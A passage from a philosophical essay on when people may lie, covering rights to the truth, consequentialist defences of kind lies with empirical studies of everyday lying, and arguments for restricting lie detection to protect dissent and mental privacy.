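Allen considers a rule that people may lie in reply to any question about their sex lives, but rejects it because parents, spouses and partners may have a right to know. She then considers a rule that people may lie in reply to any unjustified question, which would let a worker lie to a harasser who asks whether her husband is out of town. She finds even this rule too strong. A gay man whose neighbour on a plane asks whether he is gay may do better to say yes, if he safely can, and then explain that the question was prying.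 A train passenger has no right to ask whether a stranger's child is adopted, but the stranger may still have to answer truthfully and cheerfully for the child's sake. So a questioner's lack of entitlement removes one reason to tell the truth, but others may remain.

Allen gives no protection to lies that conceal rape, incest, child molestation, harassment or exploitation. People have the greatest incentive to lie when an official body makes them describe their intimate lives, and Allen thinks we should expect them to do so, even under oath. She notes that the law's privileges for spouses, patients and clients partly serve to protect privacy in such situations. She thinks officials deciding whether to prosecute, impeach or censure have a reason to treat lies about sex differently from other lies, but she doesn't conclude that people may commit perjury. This is at most a weak claim against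 punishment, and Allen thinks Clinton was wrong to use national television and government employees to further his deception.

The philosopher Sissela Bok argued that public officials must be truthful even about matters others have no business probing, because democracy depends on their credibility. Allen agrees that trust is vital but doubts that lies about consensual sex erode it much, citing Clinton's high approval ratings after he admitted deceiving the public. This evidence is rather thin, since people can approve of how a president governs without believing what he tells them. Allen also replies that investigators who publish the details of a politician's sex life may damage trust in government as much as his lies did, which seems a better argument.

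The exception for private life also appeals to people who are otherwise severe about lying. An essayist on an internet forum who urges readers to penalize liars still thinks it should be socially acceptable by default to lie about one's private life. The essayist argues that the public doesn't deserve to know whether a famous person is gay, and that we should defend that person's right to lie when there is no other way to deal with prying. This too is a claim against punishment, in this case other people's disapproval.

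### The householder, the applicant and the husband

All these writers would let the householder lie, though Grotius hesitates somewhat. The armed men have no claim to the fugitive, and silence would betray him.

They treat the applicant differently. Her lie is easy to defend under Schopenhauer's rule, because the question concerns a private matter and her answer could lose her the job. It is also easy to defend under McCarty's, because an applicant who wasn't pregnant would normally just say so, which makes a refusal revealing, and a plain "no" is the smallest lie that will work. Under Borge's test, the answer depends on whether the relationship between employer and applicant warrants a question about pregnancy, since employers plainly may expect sincere answers to some questions, such as those about qualifications. Under German employment law, it generally doesn't, and she may lie.

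Thomas's test is less promising for the job applicant, because an employer may ask about pregnancy out of ordinary commercial interest, and a question asked for that reason isn't clearly egregious. Allen's closest example is a Supreme Court nominee who is asked by senators whether he enjoys pornography. Nobody has a right to that information, and refusing to answer could end his candidacy. Even so, Allen says it isn't self-evident that he may lie, partly because we may expect public officials to tell embarrassing truths. That reason doesn't apply to someone seeking an ordinary job, so Allen's approach probably favours the applicant.

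The tests split differently over the husband who hides an affair from his wife. Constant's principle, read literally, lets him lie, since the truth would harm him and perhaps his children. His wife's question is also a trap in McCarty's sense, because answering "I'd rather not say" would reveal the affair. But McCarty's exception for the necklace thief may still apply to him. An affair isn't theft, but it usually breaks an agreement with the person asking, and it is hard to see why he should be freer than the thief to conceal what he did. Schopenhauer thought breaking a promise was a kind of lie, and he considered treachery by someone with a special duty of protection a double injustice, so he probably would not have counted the wife's question as idle curiosity.

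Borge's test clearly favours the wife, since if any relationship warrants the question, marriage does. Allen also leans towards the wife's side, but cautions that outsiders can't tell what a couple has agreed. Allen has known married couples who allowed each other affairs and lied about the arrangement to most of their acquaintances.

The husband's lie is generally easiest to defend when we ask what he would lose by telling the truth, and hardest when we ask what he owes his wife. The second question is better here because his lie interferes with her decision whether to stay. A reporter has no such decision to make. Allen imagines an official who has confessed an affair to his spouse and is trying to rebuild the marriage. She thinks it is "not plainly immoral" for him to deny the affair to the public.

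### Is the permission too vague?

Catholic writers have argued about this view most closely, partly because their church briefly seemed to endorse it. The 1994 edition of the Catechism defined lying as misleading someone "who has the right to know the truth", but the authoritative Latin edition of 1997 dropped the phrase. In *The Case Against False Assertions*, Christopher Tollefsen and Alexander Pruss argue that Catholics owe assent to what the Catechism teaches. Tollefsen also makes an objection in his book *Lying and Christian Ethics* that doesn't depend on church authority. He says the rule against killing the innocent covers a definite class of people, whereas a rule against deceiving "people with a right to the truth" leaves the moral questions unanswered, such as when people have this right, how they lose it, and whether they lose it often or rarely.

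The phrase also seems to permit lies that few people would defend. Tollefsen imagines a man who has gambled away $500 of his family's money. His wife has a right to know, but his son presumably doesn't, so it seems the man may tell his son that he gave the money to charity. John Skalko, in *Catholics and Hugo Grotius's Definition of Lying* (2015), adds a shopper who falsely tells strangers he has no money in his pocket, and a patient who entertains a waiting room with invented stories about his childhood. Their listeners have no right to the facts either.

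These examples show that a "right to the truth" can mean either a claim to be *told* something or a claim not to be *lied to* about it. The strangers in the shop have no claim to be told, but they do seem to have a claim not to be lied to, so Constant's principle needs a reason why someone who lacks the first claim should also lose the second. The arguments about trap questions provide one. When silence would give a secret away, the questioner can't get an honest response without also getting information he had no claim to. The shopper doesn't have this excuse because he could keep quiet, and neither does the gambler, who could tell his son that the money is a matter for his parents.

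Vincelette (2017), in *On the Warranted Falsehood, or in Defense of the Grotian Qualifier*, answers the charge of vagueness with three conditions, all of which a permissible falsehood must meet:

1. The questioner is seeking information to which he has no strict right. This covers prying enquirers as well as malicious ones, but not judges, doctors, parents and others who ask for a proper purpose within their role.
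2. The information would cause grave physical or spiritual harm to an innocent person if it came out. Embarrassment and inconvenience don't count.
3. The speaker has a proportionate reason, and uses the falsehood only as a last resort, after considering silence, refusal, evasion and partial truths.

The householder meets these conditions, but the shopper and the storyteller don't. Vincelette contrasts the householder with someone ordered by officials of a totalitarian state to identify certain children. Refusing would reveal nothing, so Vincelette thinks she should refuse rather than lie, possibly even if she would be killed for it. The unfaithful husband also fails the conditions, because Vincelette excludes lies that keep people out of trouble for something they shouldn't have done.

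The applicant's lie is much harder to justify under this rule than under Schopenhauer's or McCarty's view. Her employer may be prying, but losing a job offer isn't obviously a grave physical or spiritual harm. She might qualify if losing it would leave her unable to support herself, but probably not if she had another offer. A rule this strict protects few of the everyday lies that a lie detector would expose.

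Vincelette's conditions also leave room for dispute about what is grave and who is entitled to ask. The theologian Julius Dorszynski, whose work he builds on, thought that a child who had missed Mass through his own fault was allowed to lie when a nun asked him about it in front of his classmates. Vincelette sides with Tollefsen and says the child wasn't. He replies that self-defence has hard cases too, such as an attack by a relative under the influence of drugs, and people don't give up the right of self-defence because of them.

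That is a fair answer to the complaint about vagueness, but a weaker one to the worry that liars will claim the permission too easily. When someone kills and pleads self-defence, there is a body, and a court can examine the plea. Someone who believes a lie has no reason to ask for a justification, so the liar is usually the only judge of whether he met the conditions.

Skalko (2018), in *Why the Revised Grotian Definition of Lying Still Fails*, objects that Vincelette confuses whether a falsehood is permissible with whether it is a lie. Skalko sets out two ways to turn the three conditions into a definition. If a falsehood is a lie only when it fails all three, then even a pointless tall story told to the Nazis about the people in the attic isn't a lie. If failing one is enough, "lie" means little more than "unjustified falsehood", and it makes no sense to ask whether lying is ever justified.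 Most people think the householder tells a lie and is right to tell it.

Skalko is correct about the word, but the view loses little if its defenders give up the definition. They can say instead that the householder lies and is at liberty to do so. Skalko's point about martyrs would still apply. He argues that if Christians facing execution could permissibly have denied their faith, they were wrong to throw their lives away, and we should condemn them for it. Vincelette answers that denying the faith involves apostasy as well as falsehood. A more general answer is that a liberty to lie isn't a duty to lie, so someone can think that Firmus was free to lie to the emperor's officers and still admire him for refusing.

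### From a permitted lie to a claim against detection

This liberty to lie depends on who is asking, what they ask, and what silence would reveal. A woman who may lie to an employer about her pregnancy has no such liberty with her midwife. The liberty doesn't obviously extend to the friend at the concert, since the pianist is asking about her own playing. Grotius's exception for listeners who would welcome the deception might permit his lie, but only if she would be glad to learn he had lied.

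A liberty to lie doesn't by itself rule out detection, and neither does the questioner's lack of a claim to an answer. People often do no wrong by learning things that they had no claim to be told. A customer in a queue has no claim to know what the next person is buying, and may still glance at her basket. To reach a claim against detection, the view needs a further premise: **a questioner who has no claim to an answer may not extract it by machine.**

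McCarty's argument gives this premise some support, because he thinks that asking a trap question to get at a secret itself interferes with freedom. If it is wrong to pry out a secret with a question, it is presumably also wrong to use a sensor. Vincelette could say something similar, since he describes the prying questioner as an aggressor. Borge would have to rely on his principle of privacy. A right to guard one's thoughts would be worth little if anyone with the equipment were free to uncover them.

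The premise also needs a limit on which methods count as extraction, since the employer can hardly be at fault for noticing that the applicant blushes as she answers.

A claim to the truth also does not automatically include a claim to use a detector. A creditor may demand her money, but she may not pick the debtor's pocket to get it. The wife who asks about the affair has as good a claim to an honest answer as any questioner in these cases. She would still wrong her husband if she drugged him to get one, and arguably also if she secretly ran his denial through a voice analyser.

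## The view that kind lies are justified by the good they do, and the evidence

The pianist is entitled to ask her friend about her own playing, so he can't defend his lie by saying the question was none of her business. His natural defence is that the lie did her good. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so they think a lie is right when it does more good than the alternatives, whoever is asking, and wrong when it doesn't. Whether kind lies are justified therefore depends partly on what they achieve, and psychologists have collected evidence on this since the 1990s.

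### Mill's exceptions and Sidgwick's weighing

The utilitarian John Stuart Mill argued in *What Utilitarianism Is*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), that a convenient lie usually does more harm than it seems to. It dulls the liar's own feeling for truthfulness and slightly weakens people's trust in each other's word, which he considered the main support of social well-being. He allowed exceptions when withholding a fact would save someone from "great and unmerited evil" and the speaker could withhold it only by denying it. His examples are keeping information from a criminal and bad news from a person who is dangerously ill.

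The householder clearly meets these conditions. The job applicant may meet them too, since losing a job over a pregnancy is a serious and undeserved harm. Mill, however, found the exception more compelling when the lie protects someone other than the liar. The friend at the concert doesn't meet the conditions, because disappointment about a performance isn't a great evil and he could probably have found something true to say.

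The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), was more accepting of kind lies. He observed that most people wouldn't hesitate to lie to an invalid if the truth might cause a dangerous shock and there seemed to be no other way to hide it. Once we accept any lie of this kind, he argued, we can decide how far to go only by weighing what each deception gains against the damage it does to mutual confidence. By this test, even a small kindness can justify a lie if the damage to trust is smaller still, so the friend's lie at the concert might be justified.

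The example of the invalid also shows how much the answer depends on circumstances. A patient whose doctor misleads her about her chances loses a great deal if she can choose between more chemotherapy and going home, but an invalid with no such choice loses less. *Are liars ethical* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014) cites a survey in which over 55% of doctors described prognoses more positively than the facts warranted, and over 10% told patients explicit lies. Sidgwick's test gives no single verdict on these doctors, because the result depends on what each patient would have done with the truth.

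### From good results to a right

A permission to lie that depends on results is much weaker than a right. The friend may be permitted to lie to the pianist on the night of the concert but not the next morning, when she asks whether she should give up her job. The permission also places no duty on her to avoid finding out what he thinks. If she would be better off knowing, a consequentialist will want her to find out.

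Consequentialists can still support a right to lie indirectly, as a rule that society would do well to adopt. Sidgwick gives the example of a man who votes by secret ballot and lies when someone asks how he voted. Lies usually do harm by misleading the listener and making people trust each other less. Here, however, it is better that the questioner be misled, and if people stop believing what others say about their votes, that helps keep the ballot secret. Sidgwick adds that these reasons apply to every voter, so the exception to the rule against lying is really a more complicated general rule.

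Lying about how one voted supports a claim against detection better than most examples. States keep votes secret partly so that nobody can bribe or threaten voters, and a lie detector that revealed people's votes would defeat that purpose just as opening the ballot papers would. But the reason for banning the detector is to protect the secret ballot, and that reason would apply equally to a voter who refused to answer.

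A rule of this kind is harder to find for compliments, because of Shiffrin's worry that nobody could rely on them. One of Sidgwick's three replies to the related objection, that lies stop working once everyone knows they are allowed, is that we may want some statements to lose credibility. If everyone expected people to lie when asked prying questions, secrets would be safer. This reply supports the applicant's lie but not the one told by the pianist's friend, which is kind only if the pianist believes it.

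His second reply is more useful to the friend. People don't form beliefs on purely rational grounds, so a lie can still work when everyone knows such lies are allowed. Jurors know that a defence lawyer has to put the client's case as plausibly as possible, yet a skilful lawyer can still convince them that he believes it. Compliments seem to work similarly. People know that their friends flatter them and enjoy the flattery anyway, but this depends on their having no easy way to check.

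The third reply is that a lie may do no damage so long as few people imitate it. Sidgwick compares this to a bridge that would collapse under an army but can hold a single traveller. He concludes that an act may be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly. He adds that this opinion should also be kept comparatively secret, though he thinks it rarely applies.

Many parents lie to their children while teaching them not to lie. Millum (2024), in *Lying To Our Children*, describes a study of 127 American parents by the psychologist Gail Heyman and her team. About four-fifths taught their children that lying is never acceptable, and one parent taught that "good people and fairies never tell lies." Yet 78% had told their own children a lie similar to at least one in a set of invented scenarios.

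### Could the liar defend the lie in public?

Sissela Bok rejected this reliance on secrecy. In *Lying* (1978), she proposed that a lie is justified only if the liar could defend it in public to reasonable people, including people who might be deceived by it. He should first look for a truthful alternative and consider how the lie would look to the person hearing it. He has to be able to defend the general practice of lying in situations like his, but he doesn't have to warn this particular listener, since that would make the lie pointless.

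The householder's lie easily passes Bok's test, since almost everyone would accept a practice of lying to armed men who are hunting someone. The friend's case is harder to judge and probably depends, as it did for Shiffrin, on whether the pianist wants comfort or advice. The test suits the claim that good results create a right to lie, because people can't claim a right under a rule that works only while nobody knows about it.

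Bok also thought that people give up on the truth too quickly. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Imagine a world where nary a lie is told*, a 2002 article on lying and lie detection, she recommends "a flattering truth about their flowers" in place of a flattering lie about a hat. This works well unless the hat's owner asks what you think of it, since she is then likely to notice that you have changed the subject.

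The American writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris, who also looks forward to reliable lie detectors, argues in *Lying* (2011) that white lies deprive people of information they need to run their lives. He describes telling a friend that a script the friend had spent most of a year on was terrible. The friend later became a successful writer and now knows that Harris's praise for his work is sincere. Harris adds that someone who lies for another person's benefit has decided how much that person should understand about her own life.

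How much a white lie harms the listener depends on what she could do with the truth. The pianist can't play the concert again that night, but she will give other concerts and could practise differently. Millum imagines someone who falsely tells a friend that he likes her poetry, confident that his opinion won't affect what she does. She then leaves her engineering job to write full-time. The lie looked harmless to him because he misjudged how much his opinion mattered to her.

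Liars are also poorly placed to judge the benefit because they have a stake in it. The pianist's friend spares himself an awkward conversation, which makes it easy for him to believe that he is sparing her feelings. *Psychometric properties of the CEMA-A questionnaire* (Armas-Vargas, Marrero and Hernández-Cabrera, 2023) discusses earlier work on self-deception suggesting that people who aren't fully aware of their motives can sincerely claim that their lies were altruistic. The paper's questionnaire, which 1,722 adults in the Canary Islands completed, separates malicious motives from sociable, selfish and emotional ones. It relies on people's own accounts of why they lie, so it can't show how many of the sociable motives were really selfish.

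Mill acknowledged this problem but replied that every moral code has to allow some exceptions, and that people use them to deceive themselves whichever code they follow. That is true, but Sidgwick's test gives them more opportunities than most because it lets the liar weigh each lie afresh. Mill's own conditions are safer because a speaker who has to show that a lie would prevent a great and unmerited evil will find it harder to talk himself into a convenient one.

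### How often people lie, and for whom

The best-known evidence on everyday lying comes from *Lying in Everyday Life* (DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues, 1996). The researchers asked 77 American college students and 70 members of the local community to keep a diary for a week, recording every social interaction of ten minutes or more and every lie, however small. Participants counted any deliberate attempt to mislead as a lie, including by gesture or by a true statement, but not the answer "fine" to a routine "How are you?". The diaries were anonymous, and participants could write "rather not say" instead of describing a lie.

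| | Students | Community members |
|---|---|---|
| Average lies per day | 1.96 | 0.97 |
| Lies told for the liar's own sake | 45% | 57% |
| Lies told for someone else's sake | 26% | 24% |
| Lies told to annoy or hurt someone | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Lies the teller knew had been discovered | 23% | 15% |
| Lies the teller would tell again | 73% | 82% |

About a quarter of the lies were meant to help someone else. When women lied to women, these lies were as common as self-centred ones. Participants faked positive feelings in about a quarter of the lies in each group, and negative feelings in 3% or less. Many of these lies were like the friend's, such as when one participant told someone that "her muffins were the best ever."

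The lies told for the liar's own sake were not all malicious. DePaulo and colleagues included lies that protected the liar's privacy, safety or dignity in this group, and lies told for psychological reasons, such as avoiding embarrassment, outnumbered those told for practical advantage. Some lies told for others were not innocent. One participant lied about a price per square foot "to make money for the company", and the coders counted this as a lie for someone else's advantage. The customer might have classed it with the lie about the brakes. The figures therefore don't measure the proportion of lies that were malicious.

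The averages also hide large differences between people. Serota and colleagues (2010), in *Prevalence of Lying*, surveyed 1,000 American adults about their lying on a single day. Sixty per cent reported no lies, and 5% told about half of the total. Serota and Levine (2014), in *Prolific Liars*, found the same pattern in Britain. They also note that other researchers had found that people's reports of their own lying agreed with separate measures of it, which makes these figures more credible.

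A single day's record could make a usually honest person look like a frequent liar, so a later team had about 630 people keep journals for three months. According to HealthDay's *Liar, Liar*, they recorded more than 116,000 lies. Three-quarters of them consistently told between zero and two lies a day, while about 6% averaged more than six, and the top 1% told more than fifteen. Almost 90% of the lies were white lies. If kind and trivial lies became impossible, most people would tell only a few fewer lies each week, but a small number would have to change their habits completely.

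### How people judge kind liars

Most people sometimes tell kind lies, but that doesn't show that others approve of them. To find out whether people do approve, Levine and Schweitzer had participants judge a player in a simple game. The player, called the Sender, learned that a random number was 4 and sent a partner a message saying which number had come up. The partner, who had no other information, then picked a number. If the partner picked correctly, the Sender received $2 and the partner nothing. If the partner picked wrongly, the Sender received $1.75 and the partner $1. A Sender who lied was therefore probably giving up 25 cents so that a stranger could have a dollar.

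In the first experiment, 196 people rated either a Sender who lied or one who told the truth. On a seven-point scale of moral character, the liar averaged 5.03 and the truth-teller 4.30. The raters recognized that the liar was less honest (3.50 against 5.06), but they cared more about the liar's generosity.

The second experiment, with 211 people, separated what Senders intended from what happened. A computer sometimes reversed the Sender's message, so that a kind lie failed to help or a selfish one failed to hurt. These outcomes made no difference to the ratings. Kind liars again scored higher than selfish truth-tellers, by 4.80 to 4.31. But honesty still raised ratings considerably, with truth-tellers scoring 4.98 overall and liars 3.97. The finding about outcomes should worry consequentialists, because if people give a liar credit for meaning well whether or not the lie helps, he won't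 learn from their disapproval to judge better next time.

In the third experiment, 269 online participants also judged lies that made no difference to the partner. They rated the liar higher than the truth-teller when the lie helped the partner (4.88 to 3.90), but lower when it made no difference (3.62 to 4.64). Whether the lie left the Sender worse off didn't affect the ratings. So these participants approved of helpful lies and disapproved of harmless ones that helped nobody, which is a problem for anyone who wants to base a right to tell harmless lies on popular opinion.

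Levine and Schweitzer (2015) then tested whether kind lies affect trust, using a game in which one player decides how much money to pass to another. Participants passed more to people who had told kind lies, whether they had been lied to themselves or had only watched. In the last study, where participants chose whether to rely on another player's claim or check it, kind lies reduced trust. People seem to conclude that a kind liar will treat them well, but that they shouldn't take his word for things.

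These results bear on lie detection because the participants *knew* about the lies. They suggest that a person whose kind lie is discovered may keep the other person's goodwill but lose some credibility. But the benefit in these games was money, which the partner keeps after learning about the lie. The pianist can't keep the pleasure of a compliment in the same way once she knows her friend didn't mean it.

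In *Community standards of deception*, Levine (2022) studied everyday conversation rather than games and found that people consider deception ethical when it prevents unnecessary harm. They approve more of a lie when the truth would hurt more and be less useful. According to Chicago Booth's summary, *Eight ways lying seen as moral*, many participants accepted lies to people who were emotionally fragile, near death, or likely to be confused by the truth. They were also more willing to accept lies that helped someone save face in public or concentrate on something important, and lies about matters that were trivial, subjective or beyond the listener's control.

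Levine put some participants in the position of the person being lied to, and they also said they would value this kind of deception. This is close to an experimental version of Bok's test, and kind lies sometimes pass it. The friend's lie meets the test fairly well, at least on the night of the concert, when the performance is over and the question is partly a matter of taste. But people can accept a general rule and still object when someone applies it to them. For example, a woman who agrees that doctors may deceive fragile patients might be furious to learn that her own doctor considered her fragile.

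### When the liar has to guess

Matthew Lupoli, Emma Levine and Adam Greenberg studied this kind of resentment in *Paternalistic Lies* (2018). They compared lies that brought the listener something anyone would want, such as more money, with lies based on the liar's guess about what the listener would prefer. Listeners reacted much worse to the second kind, thinking less of the liar and feeling less satisfied with what they received. They felt that the liar had interfered with their choice, doubted his intentions, and often thought he had guessed wrong.

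This finding limits what the number game can show. Earning a stranger a dollar is about as clear a benefit as a lie can bring. Most real kind lies, including those to the invalid and the pianist, involve a guess about whether they will help, so the experiments most favourable to kind liars tested the lies least like everyday ones. *Moral Judgments of Unconditional Honesty* (2023) points out that research on well-meant lies is also limited because it has mostly examined single acts. A friend who says "lovely" once may seem kind, but the pianist may feel differently if the friend keeps saying it for twenty years.

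People also seem to expect honesty to go worse than it does. Emma Levine and Taya Cohen, in *You Can Handle the Truth* (2018), asked some participants to be completely honest in every conversation for three days, and others to be kind or to pay attention to how they communicated. People expected honesty to be unpleasant and to damage their relationships, but those who tried it enjoyed it more and felt more connected to others than people had predicted. Levine and Cohen found a similar gap when people discussed difficult personal questions or gave negative feedback to someone close to them. If people overestimate the harm of honesty, they probably tell some kind lies that do no good.

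Lying may also harm the liar. PsyPost's *New research brings to light the psychological costs of lying* describes research that compared people who recalled lying in a common dilemma with people who recalled telling the truth. It linked lying to lower self-esteem, even when people lied to protect someone else's feelings. The people in DePaulo's diary studies felt slightly more uncomfortable while lying than just before, and rated the conversations in which they lied as less pleasant and less intimate. Neither result proves that the lies were the cause, since people may lie more when a conversation is already going badly.

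### What people would lose if kind lies stopped working

David Nyberg, a philosopher of education who wrote a book in defence of deception, told The Christian Science Monitor that people would fight much more if they had to voice their true feelings about each other. He also said that ongoing relationships are inconceivable without deception. But he defines deception very broadly. One of his examples is a teacher who expects a student to struggle but tells him only that he will have to work hard to succeed. The teacher believes this, so he isn't lying, and he could still say it in a world without lies.

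The diary figures suggest a smaller loss, at least on an ordinary day. If a quarter of lies serve other people, the students in DePaulo and colleagues' study told about one kind lie every two days, and the community members about one every four. The participants thought the truth would have made their listeners feel only a bit worse, with average ratings of 5.8 and 6.0 on a nine-point scale where 5 meant no difference. Those are the liars' own estimates, and Levine and Cohen's results suggest they may be too high.

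It is hard to predict from this evidence what would happen if people could reliably detect lies. The diary-keepers lived among people who usually believed them, and they knew that a lie had been discovered in fewer than a quarter of cases. If such lies always failed, people would behave differently. The pianist might stop asking for opinions she didn't want to hear, or she might value praise more because she could rely on it. Her friend's silence might also come to hurt her as much as criticism. Levine and Cohen's participants come closer to this situation, but they were honest by choice for three days and could pick their words, whereas someone whose opinion a detector exposes has no chance to put it gently.

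Averages are also a poor guide to rare lies with high stakes. A week's records from 147 people would probably miss lies such as those told to hide a fugitive. Some of the lies they did record may also have protected a great deal. One participant talked with a man about his own sexual experiences and let him assume that they had been with a woman, a deception that counts the same in the totals as the compliment about the muffins.

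## The view that lie detection should be restricted so that such lies remain possible

The lies in the diary studies were mostly small, but people who want to restrict lie detection usually start with a rarer kind, told to officials who would kill someone if they knew the truth. Oskar Schindler, a German industrialist, saved more than 1,000 Jews during the Holocaust by repeatedly lying to the Nazi authorities, while spending his fortune on bribes for officials and food for his workers. The authorities investigated him and caught some of the people he was bribing. If they could have told when he was lying, he could hardly have kept his workers alive.

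Cases like his support the argument that reliable lie detection would give unjust rulers too much power. Other writers argue from privacy, holding that people's thoughts are their own and that nobody should use a machine to get at them, however good the reason. People often confuse these arguments, but the privacy argument also protects people who lie to just rulers.

### Lying to unjust rulers

An essayist who wants engineers to stop building mind-reading technology gives Schindler as the main example, along with people whose deceptions were smaller. Officials pretended not to notice forged documents when grandmothers were fleeing the break-up of Yugoslavia. Polish and Egyptian soldiers were unwilling to fire on protesters, and a regime that could read their minds would have known which ones to replace. Slominski's *On the need for a right to cognitive privacy* imagines a version of the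 householder's case in which the Nazis have accurate brain scanners, so someone hiding a Jewish family couldn't lie about it.

The essayist concedes that trains are not bad just because Italian fascists rode them, so misuse by bad rulers is not enough to justify restricting lie detection. The argument also needs the premise that detecting disloyalty helps people who rule without consent more than it helps anyone else. The essayist defends this premise by arguing that willing partners have little need to detect disloyalty in each other. Friends who enjoy working on a project together gain almost nothing from knowing who might desert it, whereas a crime boss would pay a great deal to learn which of his men will testify against him.

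Dictators would gain most from lie detection. A regime can deal with only so many rebels at once, and each rebel is gambling that enough other people secretly agree. A revolt can therefore succeed only if people hide their doubts until there are too many of them to arrest. A government that could find the doubters one at a time could "re-educate" or kill them before they found each other. The essayist imagines generals and company founders putting on a lie-detecting headband each morning and passing a short quiz on the leader's thought, which they find about as dull as workplace training.

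The premise leaves out the many people who cooperate freely but don't know each other well. The woman buying a car, for example, would gain a lot from knowing whether the seller believed what he said about the brakes. Free societies depend on dealings between strangers, so they would gain more from lie detection than the example of the happy friends suggests. A dictator's gain could still matter more, since it might keep him in power for life.

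The essay is about mind reading in general, and some commenters thought lie detection was less dangerous. One thought lie detection was probably good, though with a lot of uncertainty, and general mind reading probably bad because it would also make people easier to manipulate. Another observed that a machine for checking how much someone has drunk would affect society differently from one for checking loyalty to the leader. Both comments are reasonable, and a lie detector can't find a thought that nobody asks about. But a general-purpose detector would work on any question its operator chose. The morning quiz could ask "Are you loyal?" while a machine checked whether the "yes" was sincere, and Schindler's investigators would have known what to ask him.

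A more hopeful reply is that citizens could test their rulers. One commenter would have candidates for powerful positions prove that they intend to keep their promises. In Scientific American's *Exposing Lies*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger pictures a televised debate in which a red light comes on in front of any presidential candidate who tells a premeditated lie. He sees both attraction and danger in such a device, and asks what it would mean if citizens could no longer resist the state by lying or refusing to answer.

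Other commenters doubted that rulers would ever take the test. Politicians could plead national security or use a rigged machine, and the people who wrote the questions would probably be testing for obedience. One commenter asked how many voters would change their minds about Donald Trump if he failed, and how many would blame the detector instead. These doubts seem right about dictatorships. In a democracy with independent courts and a free press, voters might be able to make politicians take the test. Whether lie detectors would restrain the powerful or the powerless therefore depends, as another commenter said, on how power is balanced when they are invented.

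One reader complained that the essayist had not seriously compared the risks of a working lie detector with its benefits, which would include clearing some wrongly convicted people and helping to solve old crimes. Another thought that people have little chance of overthrowing a competent modern dictatorship because it can already stop them communicating. If so, lie detectors would make less difference to revolts than the essayist fears. But lies like Schindler's would still be valuable where revolt was hopeless, since his saved people while the regime was in full control.

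The argument from power also has an awkward consequence for anyone drafting a law. A dictator won't obey a ban on lie detectors, and a ban in a free country does nothing for a Schindler somewhere else unless it slows the technology down. The essayist accordingly asks people not to collect the brain recordings, build the hardware or fund the work, and thinks a boycott would come too late once the product was on sale. Promises to keep it for good uses would not help much, because trained staff and techniques spread. The essayist's example is IBM, which sold policing software in China that the authorities used in Xinjiang. (One commenter replied that somebody will build the technology regardless, and that an open release would at least give people time to prepare.)

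Within a free country, a ban on use is more a precaution against future governments. A new government that wanted to test its civil servants' loyalty would find it much easier if every ministry already had lie detectors and staff who were used to them. This is a good reason to keep governments from testing people routinely, but a weak reason to stop a car buyer from testing a seller once, unless private use would make routine government testing more likely.

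### Privacy within the skull

The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe defends mental privacy in *Is My Mind Mine?* (2009), where he called the private workings of the mind "our one impenetrable refuge". In an interview for Carnegie Council's *Ethics Matter* (2013), he argued that brain scanning threatens this refuge. Throughout history, he said, people have learned about each other only through the peripheral nervous system, which carries speech, expressions, blushing and changes in heart rate. Scanners can now take information straight from the brain, whether or not the person wants to communicate it.

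As Cook reports in *The coming battle over brain scans in the courtroom*, Wolpe concludes that the skull "should be an absolute zone of privacy", even for a suspected terrorist who knows where a bomb is about to explode. He cites Sartre's idea that a person's ultimate power is to say no, and asks what becomes of that power if officials can strap the person down and get the information anyway. According to Gizmodo's *We Need Ground Rules on How to Keep Our Brain Data Private*, he would not make an exception for officials with a warrant.

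Wolpe's boundary is poorly suited to protecting lies because it permits measuring everything that a polygraph records. A perfect polygraph could therefore expose the householder without entering the absolute zone. The appeal to Sartre also concerns refusing rather than lying. Anyone who wants to protect lies on the same grounds has to add that refusing often gives a secret away.

Nita Farahany, a legal scholar at Duke University, makes a more flexible proposal in defense of *cognitive liberty*. In an interview with the business magazine Dialogue, she describes this as a right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. It includes mental privacy, meaning control over others' access to one's thoughts. Her relatives live in Iran, and she traces part of her interest in the subject to seeing what an autocratic government does to people's ability to think and speak freely. She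 also defends white lies. In her example, a friend has bought a hideous orange couch and asks whether you love it. You might say that it's "on-trend", and you wouldn't want a neon sign over your head announcing that you were lying.

Farahany would make exceptions to mental privacy for those who specify a legitimate purpose in advance. An employer might measure how tired its workers are, for example, provided that it collected no more data than it needed and used the data for nothing else. Cook reports that she would also allow the state some very limited searches of the brain. This avoids Wolpe's difficulty with the bomb, but the protection then depends almost entirely on which purposes count as legitimate. The couch's owner could argue that hers is legitimate because she wants an honest opinion before she buys the matching chairs.

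Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, proposed four rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. They define cognitive liberty more narrowly than Farahany does, as the right to alter one's mental states by technical means and to refuse to do so (quoted in Discover). Mental privacy is the right that bears on lie detection. They define it as a right to prevent *illegitimate* access to information about one's brain, so, like Farahany's version, it needs a separate account of which access is legitimate.

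In *The Autonomous Mind*, the psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones (2019) defends the right itself, arguing that people who can't keep their thoughts private will stop thinking some of them. He cites an experiment in which participants said whatever words came to mind in response to a list, and received electric shocks after some answers. They later gave those answers less often, and some of them didn't realise why. He also cites a study by Marthews and Tucker, who found that internet searches for terms likely to cause trouble with the government fell by 10% after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013.

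These findings support the fear that surveillance makes people conform, but they apply better to constant monitoring than to a single test. Wearing a headband all day might well change how someone thought. If the pianist tested one compliment, her friend would probably become more careful about what he *said*, which is a smaller loss.

McCarthy-Jones's other argument is evolutionary and bears more directly on lying. Early humans who could work out what others were thinking had an advantage, so it became useful to hide one's thoughts, and then to spot people who were hiding theirs. On his account, people became better at lying than at detecting lies. Adults, for example, do only slightly better than chance at detecting children's lies. He argues that brain scanners, and programs that infer thoughts from behaviour, would upset this balance by overcoming defences that people have always had.

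Unlike Wolpe, McCarthy-Jones also objects to lie detection that doesn't examine the brain, such as voice analysers and programs that analyse wording. But the fact that an ability evolved doesn't by itself mean that others must not interfere with it. People also evolved the ability to hit each other, and wearing a helmet for protection wrongs no one. The evolutionary argument is more useful as a warning, because human friendships, families and politics all developed among people who could usually get away with a lie. If that changed suddenly, customs that depend on it might fail before people developed new ones.

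### Why is a machine worse than a face?

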